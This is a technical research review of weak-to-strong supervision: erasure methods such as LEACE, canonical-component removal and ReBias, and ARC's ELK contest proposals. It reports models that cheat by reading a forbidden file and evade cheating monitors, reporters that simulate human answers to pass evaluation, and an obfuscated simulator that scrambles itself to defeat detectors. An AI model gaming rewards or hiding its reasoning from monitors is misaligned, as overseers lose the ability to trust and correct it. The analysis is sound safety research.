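For a weak supervisor, the equivalent would be to recalibrate the student separately on the questions the supervisor labelled "yes" and those it labelled "no". This also requires gold labels, plus a weak label for each new question. It would do more harm than good if the effects were as large as on the radiographs. The drop from 0.995 to 0.73 would apply to pairs where the supervisor was right on both questions, and the improvement from 0.226 to 0.73 to pairs where it was wrong on both. At 80% accuracy, the supervisor is right on both questions 16 times as often as it is wrong on both.

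### Results on 85 pairs of facial attributes

One medical dataset provides only one strength of association, so He and colleagues repeated the comparison on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities labeled for 40 attributes, such as smiling or wearing lipstick. For each pair of attributes, they treated one as the task and erased the other. They chose 100 pairs in advance and tested the 85 that had enough images in every combination of the two attributes, each with four general-purpose encoders. They used 20% of the people for exploratory work and did not look at the other 80% until the main experiment.

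Within-class erasure helped only when the two attributes were strongly associated. In the most strongly associated third of attribute pairs, it removed about two thirds of the linear classifier's loss from pairs of images that differed in the erased attribute. In the middle third, it made almost no difference. In the weakest third, it did very slightly more damage than LEACE, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one.

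The team had planned to test whether the method reduced this loss on average over all 85 pairs, and that test failed. The average loss fell with all four encoders, with p-values of 0.014 to 0.039, but correcting for twelve tests raised these to between 0.056 and 0.109. Because of a flaw in the plan, only 356 of the 1,000 random resamples used to calculate the p-values were valid.

The failure matters less for weak supervision because most of the associations tested were weak. Even in the strongest third, the average association was 0.226, which corresponds to a supervisor that is right only 61% of the time. Only one pair, smiling and high cheekbones, had a stronger association than an 80%-accurate supervisor would have. The evidence about strong associations therefore comes mostly from the radiographs, where the benefit was much larger.

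### When the student's layers keep learning

He and colleagues froze the encoders in both of their experiments, so the encoders could not adapt to the erasure. Fel and colleagues instead let an entire image model keep learning during erasure. They trained it to tell land birds from water birds on images in which the background always matched the type of bird, and used LEACE to erase information about the background at the ninth layer.

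At that layer, a new linear classifier could barely detect the background, with an AUROC of 0.59. A nonlinear classifier still scored above 0.98, and within two layers the background was linearly readable again. LEACE had made the average representation the same for both backgrounds, but the correlations between coordinates still differed between them. Later layers could turn that difference back into a linear signal.

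Freezing the student avoids this but leaves some of its ability unused. On a subset of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues used gold labels to train linear classifiers on the frozen activations of an untuned model. These averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the linear classifier on gold labels, accuracy reached 78%. A team could therefore fine-tune the student on weak labels, freeze it, and use gold labels both to fit a within-class eraser and to train a new answer layer. Burns and colleagues reached 78% without erasure, so the eraser would have to improve on that figure.

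## Erasing the weak model's activations: a biased vision network and an expert's view

Erasing a weak model's activations requires no gold labels, whereas erasing a supervisor's signed errors within each true answer requires them for enough of the supervisor's mistakes. To erase the activations, a team runs the same unlabelled questions through the weak model and the student, then fits the eraser on the paired activations. This requires access to the weak model's internals, so it doesn't work for human supervisors or for models that a company offers only through an online interface.

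The drawback of erasing the activations is that it can remove much more from the student than erasing the weak label, which removes one direction. LEACE removes everything in the student that correlates with any of the weak model's dimensions, so it can remove as many directions as the weak model has dimensions. Language models of the sizes in EleutherAI's replication, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, typically have 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions per layer. Erasing the smaller model's activations from the larger one could therefore remove a quarter of the student's dimensions, and erasing those of a weak model as wide as the student could remove all of them.

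That quarter would probably hold more than a quarter of the information the student needs. A weak model computes its score for "yes" as a weighted sum of its last-layer activations. If the student's representation is uncorrelated with all of those activations, it is also uncorrelated with the score, so this erasure does roughly the same damage as erasing the weak label. It also removes the student's linear information about whatever else the weak model represents, such as a question's topic or grammar.

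LEACE tends to remove the maximum number of dimensions even when the two models have little in common, because chance alone makes almost every covariance nonzero in a finite sample.

### Removing only strongly shared directions

*Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) describes a less drastic method, developed to audit medical predictors. Doctors often reduce raw data to a few features they consider relevant, which the paper calls the expert view. A network trained on the raw data may predict better, and the audit is meant to find what that network uses beyond the expert view. The researchers erase from the raw-data network what it shares with a second network trained on the expert view, then test whether the remainder still helps prediction. The raw-data network corresponds to the student and the expert network to the weak model.

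The method relies on canonical correlation analysis, a statistical technique from the 1930s. It finds a weighted sum of the student's activations and a weighted sum of the weak model's activations that correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation. The analysis then finds the next most correlated pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until there are as many pairs as the smaller model has dimensions. The result is a list of directions ordered from most to least shared.

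Shared canonical component removal deletes from the student only the directions whose canonical correlation is at least a threshold τ. Its formula is the same as LEACE's, apart from a correction for small samples, but the projection P covers only these directions. The method becomes LEACE when τ is close to zero and changes nothing when τ is above the first canonical correlation.

Between those extremes, the method guarantees less than linear guardedness does. After erasure, no weighted sum of the student's activations has a correlation of τ or more with any weighted sum of the weak model's activations. At τ = 0.4, for example, a linear predictor trained on the student's representation can explain less than 16% (0.4²) of the variance in the weak model's score.

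Tello Ayala and colleagues illustrate the difference with four independent factors. The student represents each one exactly, in its own coordinate. The expert represents the first exactly and has only noisy versions of the others:

| Factor | Variance in the student | Correlation with the expert's version |
|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0.7 |
| F₁ | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| F₂ | 0.02 | 0.3 |

Because the factors are independent, the canonical correlations are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. None is zero, so exact LEACE removes all four coordinates and leaves the student with nothing, even though the expert's version explains only 9% of the variance in F₁ and F₂. A threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 removes S and A but keeps F₁ and F₂. A lower threshold removes everything, and a higher one removes only S. The small variance of F₁ and F₂ doesn't affect these results, because the method whitens the data first.

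A simpler method is to predict the student's coordinates from the expert's by linear regression and subtract the prediction. For A, this leaves A − 0.7Q, where Q is the expert's noisy version of A. The remainder is uncorrelated with Q, but a linear predictor can still recover 51% of A's variance from it. Subtraction also adds the expert's noise to the student's representation. If the expert is a weak supervisor, that noise includes its mistakes, so this method has the same flaw as subtracting average differences from the radiographs.

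Removing A is the aim of an audit, but it is a loss for a student. The student represents A exactly and the weak model represents it only roughly, so A is the kind of knowledge that could make the student better than its supervisor. The eraser deletes the whole coordinate, including the 51% of its variance that the weak model's version of A cannot explain.

In the running example, a threshold helps if the student represents only the true answer *t* and the weak model represents only its own label *w*. The canonical correlation between *t* and *w* is 0.6, so any threshold above 0.6 leaves the student unchanged, whereas LEACE reduces it to guessing. If the student also represents *w*, the first canonical correlation is 1, so the thresholded method removes *w* and leaves *t* − 0.6*w*, as LEACE does.

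With balanced classes, the correlation between the truth and the weak label is 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the supervisor's accuracy. A threshold that protects an accurate representation of the truth must therefore rise with *a*. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the threshold would have to exceed 0.8. It may have to be even higher, because a weak model's activations can contain more information about the truth than its answers do.

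### What the erased representation can do alone

Tello Ayala and colleagues also built images with four patches, where the strength of each pattern encoded one of the factors. The label was "yes" whenever A + F₁F₂ was positive. The expert's images showed noisy versions of the factors, with correlations of 0.95 for A and 0.3 for F₁ and F₂. Both networks had 64-dimensional representations.

When the team froze two such networks and fitted different erasers to them, exact LEACE removed 63 or 64 of the 64 directions in each of five runs, while the threshold method with τ = 0.4 removed two or three. The threshold method cut the share of A's variance that a linear predictor could explain from 83% to 1%, and left the share for F₁ at 69%. A quadratic predictor could still explain 66% of A's variance, so this method leaves nonlinear information about A too.

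The eraser can remove only what is linearly readable in the other network's activations. In a separate trial with a correlation of 0.7, the expert network learned almost nothing about A, and the linear predictor's score for A stayed at 0.88 after erasure. A team would therefore have to choose a layer of the weak model that represents its mistakes.

In all these experiments, the final predictor still receives the expert's features alongside the erased representation. If the eraser removes something that the expert also represents, the predictor can get it back from there. A student has no second input of this kind, and giving it the weak model's activations would bring back the mistakes too. We should therefore look at how well the erased representation predicts the true label alone. The table gives AUROCs for linear predictors on the synthetic images and on angiograms, which are X-ray images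 of the heart's arteries:

| Input to the predictor | No erasure | LEACE | Threshold method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images, erased representation alone | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.913 |
| Synthetic images, with the expert's features | 0.999 | 0.838 | 0.992 |
| Angiograms, erased representation alone | 0.819 | 0.500 | 0.708 |
| Angiograms, with the expert's features | 0.819 | 0.567 | 0.715 |

In both cases, LEACE left nothing a linear predictor could use. On the synthetic images, the threshold method appears to reduce accuracy very little if the predictor has the expert's features, but without them accuracy fell from 98.4% to 82.4%. Performance fell much less for predictors that could use nonlinear traces, which reached 95.5% accuracy on the synthetic images and an AUROC of 0.807 on the angiograms.

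### Results on patients

The strongest evidence for a threshold comes from the records of 155,552 patients taking antidepressants, where the task was to predict who would drop out of treatment. The raw view had 256 codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs, and the expert view had only the five psychiatric codes among them. Both included age and demographic data. Tello Ayala and colleagues trained the networks at one hospital and tested them at three others, with these AUROCs:

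| Test hospital | Expert view only | Both views, no erasure | LEACE | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.565 | 0.615 | 0.564 | 0.593 | 0.613 |
| C | 0.574 | 0.608 | 0.574 | 0.592 | 0.605 |
| D | 0.555 | 0.583 | 0.554 | 0.576 | 0.578 |

With LEACE, the predictor did no better than with the expert view alone, so the other 251 codes no longer helped. With τ = 0.4, the predictor kept nearly all of the benefit from those codes. The same erasure made the psychiatric codes much harder to recover linearly from the raw-data network, with AUROCs falling from 0.87–0.93 to 0.64–0.69. But the predictor had the psychiatric codes as a separate input throughout, so the table cannot show how much removing them would hurt a student's performance.

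The heart experiment was less successful. The task was to detect coronary artery disease from a single angiogram frame, and the expert view was an outline of the vessels drawn by another network. The AUROC was 0.822 without erasure, 0.792 with τ = 0.1 and 0.788 with τ = 0.3. At both thresholds, the erased image features added nothing measurable to the expert features.

The threshold also changed which input the network relied on. With τ = 0.5, blanking the outline lowered the AUROC by 0.261 and blanking the image had essentially no effect. With τ = 0.7, blanking the image lowered it by 0.387 and blanking the outline had little effect.

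The finished erasers for τ = 0.3 and τ = 0.9 both removed no directions, yet the second network scored 0.831. The difference may have arisen during training, when the team recomputed the eraser on every batch of 32 images. Chance correlations are larger in small batches, so the lower threshold may have kept removing image features until the network learned to work without them. There was only one run per threshold, so this is a guess. If it is right, a student trained with such an eraser could fail to develop useful features that the finished eraser would not have removed.

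In the skin experiment, the networks predicted whether a lesion was malignant. The raw view was a photograph, and the expert view was 45 of the 48 features that dermatologists had annotated. In two runs with τ = 0.4, adding the erased photograph features to the annotations lowered the log loss by 0.073 and 0.051. But the full network's AUROC was lower with erasure (0.845 and 0.805) than without it (0.873 and 0.875).

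On a second collection of photographs, adding the photograph features raised the log loss by 0.937 and 0.739 without erasure, and by 0.187 and 0.229 with erasure. Erasure therefore made the features less harmful on unfamiliar data, but leaving them out still gave a lower loss.

### ReBias: independence from a biased network

*Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2020) introduced ReBias, an earlier method that penalises any statistical dependence between two networks, including nonlinear dependence. The method is meant for biases that are hard to label. For example, image classifiers often recognise objects by texture instead of shape, but nobody can list all possible textures and tag every image with one. It is much easier to build a network that can detect little except texture, by restricting it to small patches of the image. ReBias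 trains a normal network on the task while pushing it to be independent of this biased one.

The measure of dependence is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It calculates how similar each pair of images in a batch is in each network's features, then checks whether the same pairs are similar in both. Suppose one network groups four images as {1, 2} and {3, 4}. If the other network groups them the same way, the score is at its highest. If it groups them as {1, 3} and {2, 4}, the score is zero, because knowing one grouping doesn't help predict the other. With the similarity function that Bahng and colleagues chose, a score of zero over the whole population means complete independence.

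Training alternates between the two networks. With *f* for the normal network, *g* for the biased one and L for a network's loss on the true labels, the steps are:

- change *f* to lower L(*f*) + λ × HSIC(*f*, *g*);
- change *g* to lower L(*g*) − HSIC(*f*, *g*), with the weight on L(*g*) also adjustable.

The second step trains the biased network to use whatever texture features the normal network still depends on, so the first step can then discourage their use. Bahng and colleagues set both weights to 1 in all their experiments. A team with a fixed weak supervisor would need only the first step.

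Their most controlled test used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit had its own colour, which appeared behind it in nearly all the training images, while the test images had random colours. The biased network could see only one pixel at a time, so it learned only the colours. Chakraborty and Das (2021), in *RC2020 Report*, repeated the test with the original code and added weaker biases. The accuracies on random colours were:

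| Training images with the digit's own colour | Plain network, original | ReBias, original | Plain network, repeated | ReBias, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.4% | 22.7% | 10.2% | 21.1% |
| 99.7% | 33.4% | 64.2% | 48.6% | 62.0% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 76.0% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| 95% | not tested | not tested | 96.9% | 96.5% |
| 90% | not tested | not tested | 98.1% | 97.9% |

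ReBias does help at extreme levels of bias, but its largest gain shrank from 31 points to 13 in the repetition because the plain network did better. ReBias no longer helped once even 1% of the images had a different colour. These images had correct labels and were apparently enough to teach the plain network the shapes of the digits.

A student trained on weak labels sees no such exceptions. Its labels match the weak model's answers on every question, even though those answers are correct on only 80% of questions in the running example. Training on the labels therefore always favours the weak model's features, and only the penalty works against them.

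The results on natural photographs are more encouraging about whether a network can keep correct knowledge it shares with a weak model while being trained to be independent of it. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the texture network was right 67.7% of the time, so much of what it had learned was correct. Training a normal network to be independent of it still raised the normal network's accuracy from 90.8% to 91.9%. Accuracy also rose from 88.8% to 90.5% on a test that gave more weight to rare combinations of texture and class, and from 24.9% to 29.6% on photographs selected because they fool such networks.

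In a similar experiment on videos, the biased network took only still frames as input. ReBias raised accuracy from 18.9% to 22.4% on clips of mime artists, who perform actions without the usual props or scenery. A moderate penalty therefore does not seem to remove much correct knowledge when the labels are correct.

Chakraborty and Das could not reproduce the ImageNet result. Their gradients grew out of control after the first pass through the data, and accuracy on the standard test fell to 0%. Their graphics card could fit only 16 images per batch, compared with 128 in the original, and Bahng and colleagues confirmed that HSIC needs large batches. A batch of 128 contains 8,128 pairs of images, while a batch of 16 contains only 120. Chakraborty and Das also tried adding up the gradients from eight small batches, but this gives only 960 pairs and does not solve the problem. Their biased network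 also scored 0% on one of the tests without any HSIC penalty, so something else may have been wrong, and the failure is weak evidence against the method.

### Shared features can be right or wrong

Neither method uses any information about whether a shared feature is correct. Bahng and colleagues acknowledge that their biased network may capture important signals as well as biases, which is why they add a penalty instead of requiring independence. The threshold method at least ranks the shared directions, but it ranks them by how closely the two models agree. For a student that judges whether film reviews are positive, the main cases might be:

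| Feature | Likely canonical correlation | Effect of a threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain praise, which both models detect correctly | High | Removed |
| A mistaken rule that the student has copied, such as "long reviews are positive" | High | Removed |
| Sarcasm, which the student detects well and the weak model poorly | Low | Kept |
| A mistake of the weak model that the student does not represent | Low | Nothing to remove |

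A threshold can preserve the student's understanding of sarcasm, which LEACE would probably erase. But it can't separate the praise from the mistaken rule, and the praise usually matters more.

A team could instead compare the canonical correlations before and after training on the weak labels, and erase only the directions whose correlations had increased. This would spare plain praise if the student already detected it, and would still need no gold labels. But it would also erase true things the student had learned from its supervisor, along with the mistakes.

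With gold labels, the team could compute the canonical correlations separately among questions with the same true answer, as TC-LEACE does for a single variable. Correlations that exist only because both models are right would then disappear. The models would still share harmless features such as topic and style, so the supervisor's mistakes would be one shared direction among perhaps hundreds, and not necessarily the strongest.

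### Choosing the threshold or the penalty weight

Neither method needs gold labels for fitting, but both need them for choosing how strongly to erase. Tello Ayala and colleagues recommend the lowest threshold at which their combined predictor does as well as a network trained on the raw data, a comparison that requires gold labels. Their rule also assumes that the predictor has the expert's features, which compensate for what the eraser removes. For a student without those features, following the rule would often mean erasing very little.

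Weak validation labels are a bad substitute for gold ones when choosing the threshold τ, as they are for λ in KnowMAN. Tuning τ on weak labels would tend to give a value too high to remove anything. Choosing τ on a gold validation set should take far fewer gold labels than estimating the direction of the supervisor's errors, but the best value can differ between tasks. On the skin photographs, lowering τ from 0.4 to 0.2 reduced the full network's AUROC from 0.845 to 0.708 in one run and from 0.805 to 0.785 in the other.

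Finding the right place to stop the ReBias penalty also requires gold labels. If the student's features were independent of the weak model's, its answers would be independent of the weak label, and the accuracy limit of 1.5 − *a* would apply. We can estimate how far the penalty should go by applying HSIC to the answers in the running example, counting two questions as similar when they get the same answer. On a scale where an exact copy of the supervisor scores 1, the ordinary student, which agrees with the supervisor on 88% of questions, scores 0.58, and a perfect student scores 0.36. The penalty should therefore stop lowering the score at about 0.36, which is (2*a* − 1)², and the team cannot calculate that without knowing the supervisor's accuracy.

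The threshold method also needs a large number of unlabelled questions, because chance produces strong canonical correlations when both models have many dimensions. If the activations of a 4,096-dimensional student and a 1,024-dimensional weak model were completely unrelated, a standard formula for random data gives these values for the largest canonical correlation in a sample:

| Unlabelled questions | Largest correlation by chance |
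|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.85 |
| 100,000 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 |

With 10,000 questions, a threshold of 0.4 would remove many directions that the models do not share. The small-sample correction reduces this problem, though Tello Ayala and colleagues tested it only on representations with at most 64 dimensions. A team could also compress both sets of activations to 256 dimensions first, which would lower the chance value for 10,000 questions to 0.32. The eraser would then miss any mistakes that the compression discarded from the weak model's activations.

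## Erasing what a human supervisor would believe: proposals from the ARC contest

A human supervisor has no activations for a team to erase. A team could instead train a network to simulate the human, then erase the simulated human's beliefs from the student. Contestants proposed several versions of this in early 2022, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, offered prizes for ways to make a model report what it knows. Entries had to describe a training method but didn't need to include an experiment. ARC judged each method by looking for any conceivable situation in which it would fail, so its verdicts are about the worst case, not what usually happens in training.

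### One predictor and two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault that protects a diamond to explain the problem. A network called the predictor receives the start of a camera recording and a plan for operating the vault, and predicts what the camera will show next. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond but the camera still shows it in place. To predict that recording correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering, but a person who watches the predicted video sees nothing wrong.

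The team therefore adds a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" It trains the reporter on people's answers about situations simple enough for them to understand. Two very different reporters fit those answers equally well:

- The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts that into human terms.
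- The human simulator takes only the plan and the video from the predictor, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

The human is the weak supervisor here, and the reporter is the student. A reporter that answers truthfully and one that simulates human answers disagree only where people would be fooled. If people make any mistakes in the training answers, the simulator fits those answers better because it copies the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the training answers contain no mistakes, but this assumption doesn't hold in weak-to-strong training.

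Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved formal versions of both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that earns the maximum reward in every situation is a simulator of the evaluator. So a student can be truthful only by doing worse at the task it is trained on, and an erasure has to be strong enough to outweigh the lost reward. Even if the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, a method that does not distinguish between equally capable agents may still produce the simulator.

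Erasure treats two students differently if they give the same answers but have different internals. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback based on a model's internals to future work. In the contest rules, published in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center encouraged entrants to penalize a model's structure as well as its behavior.

### Proposals to penalize a simulated human

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* report 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. One category with honorable mentions covered ways to train a reporter that would be no help in predicting people's beliefs. Since a human simulator presumably contains some model of the human, a team might be able to detect it. ARC lists three ways to try:

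- train another model to predict the human's behavior from the reporter's activations;
- measure how much the reporter has to change before it predicts the human well;
- look for structural similarities between the reporter and a model known to predict people.

One of these contestants described an adversarial version in the discussion after the results. A separate human simulator learns to predict how a person would explain their answer. A detector then learns to predict the simulator's activations from the reporter's activations. The reporter learns both to answer questions correctly and to make the detector fail. The contestant targeted the activations because a reporter could appear bad at predicting explanations while still simulating the human internally. Hiding the working state of that simulation on real inputs should be harder.

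### The human's answer and the state behind it

These proposals mix two concepts, the human's answer and the internal state that produces it. On the training questions, the answer is simply the weak label, and an adversary that erases it can't make training prefer the translator. The student's loss T and the adversary's loss A then measure the same thing, which is how well the representation predicts the human's answer. For ideal networks and a human who is right 80% of the time, as in the running example, the losses are:

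| What the reporter represents | T | A | T − λA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the human would answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The truth | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50(1 − λ) |
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69(1 − λ) |

Training minimizes the total in the last column. The human simulator has the lowest total when λ is below 1, and the reporter that represents nothing has the lowest when λ is above 1. The translator does not have the lowest total at any value of λ.

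The simulated human's internal state contains much more, such as what the person noticed in the video and how sure they are. But it also contains the answer, because the simulator computes the answer from it, so erasing the whole state has the same drawbacks as erasing a real network's activations.

A better target would be a part of the state that the right answer does not reveal. ARC similarly says that these proposals need a definition of "predicting human behavior" that is distinct from "reporting well". It suggests predicting people's estimates of their own uncertainty, or their answers to questions they are unsure about, which the training set leaves out.

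### A truthful reporter also predicts what people believe

This requirement is the closest ARC comes to objecting that a reporter with access to the truth can predict most of what people believe, because people are usually right. On training questions that people answer correctly, it can predict all of their answers, so an adversary trained to predict those answers would penalize both reporters equally.

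Using uncertain questions helps. Suppose a person gives "yes" a probability of 70% on half the questions and 30% on the other half, and the answer is "yes" for 70% of the first half and 30% of the second. The adversary has to guess which probability the person gave. The table shows the adversary's loss for this person and for two more confident people. Training rewards the reporter for increasing this loss.

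| Person's confidence in the likelier answer | Reporter represents the person's belief | Reporter represents the truth | Reporter represents nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.69 |

At 70% confidence, the penalty strongly favors the translator over the simulator, and the reporter gains only another 0.08 by discarding the truth. At 99%, the penalty is almost the same for both, and nearly all of the pressure on the reporter is to discard the truth.

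However, a reporter that represents nothing does best in every row, and these questions have no training labels to prevent that. Training could produce a reporter that is truthful on easy questions and useless on hard ones, which are the ones ARC wants answered. Such a reporter may be hard to learn, because it would need to recognize which questions people find hard. A team could also stop the penalty at the translator's value, but calculating that value requires knowing how often people are right at each level of confidence, which takes gold labels on hard questions.

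### The obfuscated simulator

ARC's own counterexample to the category doesn't depend on how often people are right. It goes as follows:

1. Suppose that simulating the human is much simpler and faster than translating. ARC allows this because the predictor could be enormous while the model of the human stays the same size.
2. Take the human simulator and scramble its program, so that it gives the same answers but other models can't easily adapt its inner workings to predict people.
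3. Scrambling makes the program larger and slower. If the gap in step 1 is wide enough, the scrambled simulator is still simpler and faster than the translator.
4. The adversary finds nothing it can use in either reporter, so training has no reason to prefer the translator.

Unscrambling the program can be harder than learning to predict people from scratch, so the adversary gains nothing from reading the program. Choosing a different concept to erase would not help, because a student could scramble its knowledge of the weak label or of the supervisor's errors in the same way. Linear erasers are even easier to evade, as the bird classifier showed.

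Cryptographers study an extreme form of scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation, which one commenter objected is far too inefficient. In 2017, scrambling a function that only checks whether 32 inputs are all true took 23.5 minutes and produced an 11.6-gigabyte file. ARC replied that the overhead is a constant factor, while the gap between simulating and translating has no limit, and that much weaker scrambling would be enough. ARC also thought that gradient descent could probably learn to use a scrambled reporter's activations. But for the penalty to work, unscrambling the simulator has to be easier than turning the translator into a simulator. The counterexample therefore rules out a guarantee but gives little reason to expect scrambled simulators in ordinary training.

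Milder evasion happens in practice. In the 2026 reinforcement learning paper *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, models penalized for detected cheating kept cheating, almost entirely in ways the monitor missed.

### Counterexamples that a perfect adversary would not fix

Two related strategies in the contest were meant to erase the video instead of the belief, on the grounds that a human simulator needs the video and a translator may not. In one, a second network called a reconstructor receives the same predictor activations as the reporter and tries to predict the video. The team penalizes the reporter when the reconstructor succeeds.

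ARC's objection has the same structure as an example from Christiano and colleagues. A thief first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the thief will take it. A reporter can therefore read only the activations needed to predict what people will believe, and answer "yes, it is still in the room". Those activations may reveal less about the video than the ones a translator needs, in which case the bad reporter gets the lower penalty.

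The other strategy, which won prizes, compresses the predictor's state until it can be used to answer a set of questions but not to reproduce the video. However, the compressor could simulate the human and store only a compact code for the answers a person would find plausible. The reconstructor would then fail to reproduce the video, as intended, but the stored answers would contain all the human's mistakes. ARC is unsure whether such a compressor is computationally feasible.

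In both cases the adversary works perfectly, but the erased concept is the wrong one. Erasing a particular simulated human has a similar weakness. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that many reporters other than the human simulator could fit the training answers without translating. For example, a student could simulate a more careful person, or one with better tools, and an eraser fitted to the actual supervisor might miss that person's mistakes.

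ARC also considered the opposite approach, labelling each answer with the evaluator's quality and then asking for the answers of a better evaluator than any in training. Harris and colleagues later tested something similar. ARC worried that the simplest way to fit such data is to model how the answers arose at each level of quality, and that this model could behave badly at a level no real evaluator reaches.

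### What it takes to simulate a supervisor

Training the simulator requires many human answers, on hard questions as well as easy ones, but no gold labels, because the answers don't have to be right. People may also have to state their confidence or explain their reasoning, which takes more work per question than giving ordinary weak labels.

The team needs gold labels to check that the simulator reproduces human mistakes. In the running example, the supervisor is right 80% of the time, so a network that always gave the true answer would agree with the supervisor 80% of the time. It would look like a fairly good simulator, but erasing its state would erase the truth. The team therefore has to measure agreement on questions the supervisor got wrong. Estimating that agreement to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 mistakes, and finding that many takes about 500 gold labels.

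Checking the internal state is harder because people's answers reveal only part of it. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) shows the kind of data this requires. The researchers used a network of related beliefs to simulate people in debates. For comparison, 76 real people reported their beliefs about the debated claim and every related claim before and after a debate. A language model rated how human the behavior looked, giving the simulated people 81.3 and the real people 80.0. Two simulators that relied on a language model scored below 65.

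A simulator can predict answers well without having a realistic state. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulated chatbot users that produce a hidden evaluation of the chatbot's reply before they respond. When this evaluation contained only a rating, the simulators reproduced users' feedback best but were the least realistic overall. Adding written thoughts made them more realistic but their feedback somewhat less accurate. A team that picks its simulator by how well it predicts answers could therefore erase a state that no human has.

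### Experiments on related concepts

A search up to December 2026 found no experiment that trained a human simulator and erased the simulator's state from a reporter. The closest experiments penalize or measure something simpler.

Fel and colleagues, who also ran the bird experiment, gave a model a number task and told it not to read a file that contained the target. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model went from reading the file about 15% of the time to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. When the team shaped the reward using an internal direction associated with this cheating, the model cheated less and still learned the task. The effect carried over to chess puzzles.

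So a penalty based on internal representations can work without the model immediately evading it. But a model can solve the task without cheating, whereas a model that is right about most questions must often agree with a mostly correct human. One variant also computed the penalty from a frozen copy of the original model, whose representations training could not alter. However, the copy processes only the model's output text, so it would not detect a human simulator hidden in the model's own activations.

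Other work tries to stop models from deferring to a user's opinion. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) trained a classifier on a reward model's activations to recognize deferential answers, then subtracted its score from the reward. This required examples labelled as deferential or not. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) measures how far a model's preference shifts towards the user's answer when the prompt states the user's belief, and tries to reduce that shift to zero. A perfectly accurate model can reach zero, because researchers can pair the same question with either belief. They can't vary a supervisor's real beliefs in this way, so those beliefs remain correlated with the truth.

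Researchers can vary what the student believes about its supervisor. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained models to believe that graders prefer double quotation marks, then tested whether they would follow the graders or OpenAI's leaders, who preferred single ones. A similar test could show whether a student still depends on its supervisor after an erasure. The test uses the student's answers instead of its activations, so scrambling would not directly defeat it. But a student could pass and still copy its supervisor's mistakes if it had learned the supervisor's habits without forming any explicit belief about the supervisor.

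## Erasing a learned predictor of supervisor error

A simulated human, like a weak model's activations, contains the supervisor's correct beliefs as well as its mistakes. A team could try to target only the mistakes by using an error variable, which is 1 on a question if the weak label differs from the gold label and 0 if they agree. In the running example, it is 1 on 200 of the 1,000 questions.

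This definition assumes that the gold labels are right, which is not always true. In the chess experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the filter selected a set of the weak model's moves, about 5% of which counted as errors. Replacing those errors with the gold moves made students slightly worse at all four sizes tested, probably because some of the "errors" were good moves.

Erasing supervisor error would take four steps:

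1. Obtain gold labels for a random sample of the weakly labelled questions, and record where the supervisor was wrong.
2. Train a predictor of these errors on the student's activations or the weak model's.
3. Apply the predictor to the remaining questions, so that each has an estimated chance of error.
4. Erase that estimate from the student with LEACE or an adversary.

A learned predictor adds little if it is a linear regression on the student's own activations, because LEACE then removes essentially the same direction as it would with the sampled errors alone. A predictor can add something if it is nonlinear or uses another model's activations. Which model it uses may not matter much, since *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that language models are not consistently better at predicting their own correctness than that of other models. This suggests that a team could use the student's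 activations when the supervisor is a person.

A search up to December 2026 found no experiment that carries out the fourth step on a weakly supervised student. Existing work uses predicted errors to drop, replace or reweight labels.

This target is appealing because erasing it may not harm a perfect student. In the running example, the supervisor is wrong on 20% of the true "yes" questions and 20% of the true "no" questions, so knowing the true answer does not help predict an error. A student that represents only the truth therefore already guards the error variable, and LEACE leaves it unchanged. The accuracy limit of 1.5 − *a* from erasing the weak label does not apply here.

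### Three adversaries

Unfortunately, a student that copies every mistake may also lose nothing, depending on what information the adversary receives. The table gives an ideal adversary's loss when predicting supervisor errors for three students. Training rewards the student for making this loss high. The truthful student always gives the true answer, and the imitator always gives the weak label. The ordinary student agrees with 95% of the supervisor's correct labels and 60% of its mistakes. A loss of 0.50 means that the adversary can use only the overall error rate of 20%, and a loss of 0 means that it identifies every error.

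| What the adversary receives | Truthful student | Imitator | Ordinary student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Student's answer and weak label | 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Student's answer and true answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 |

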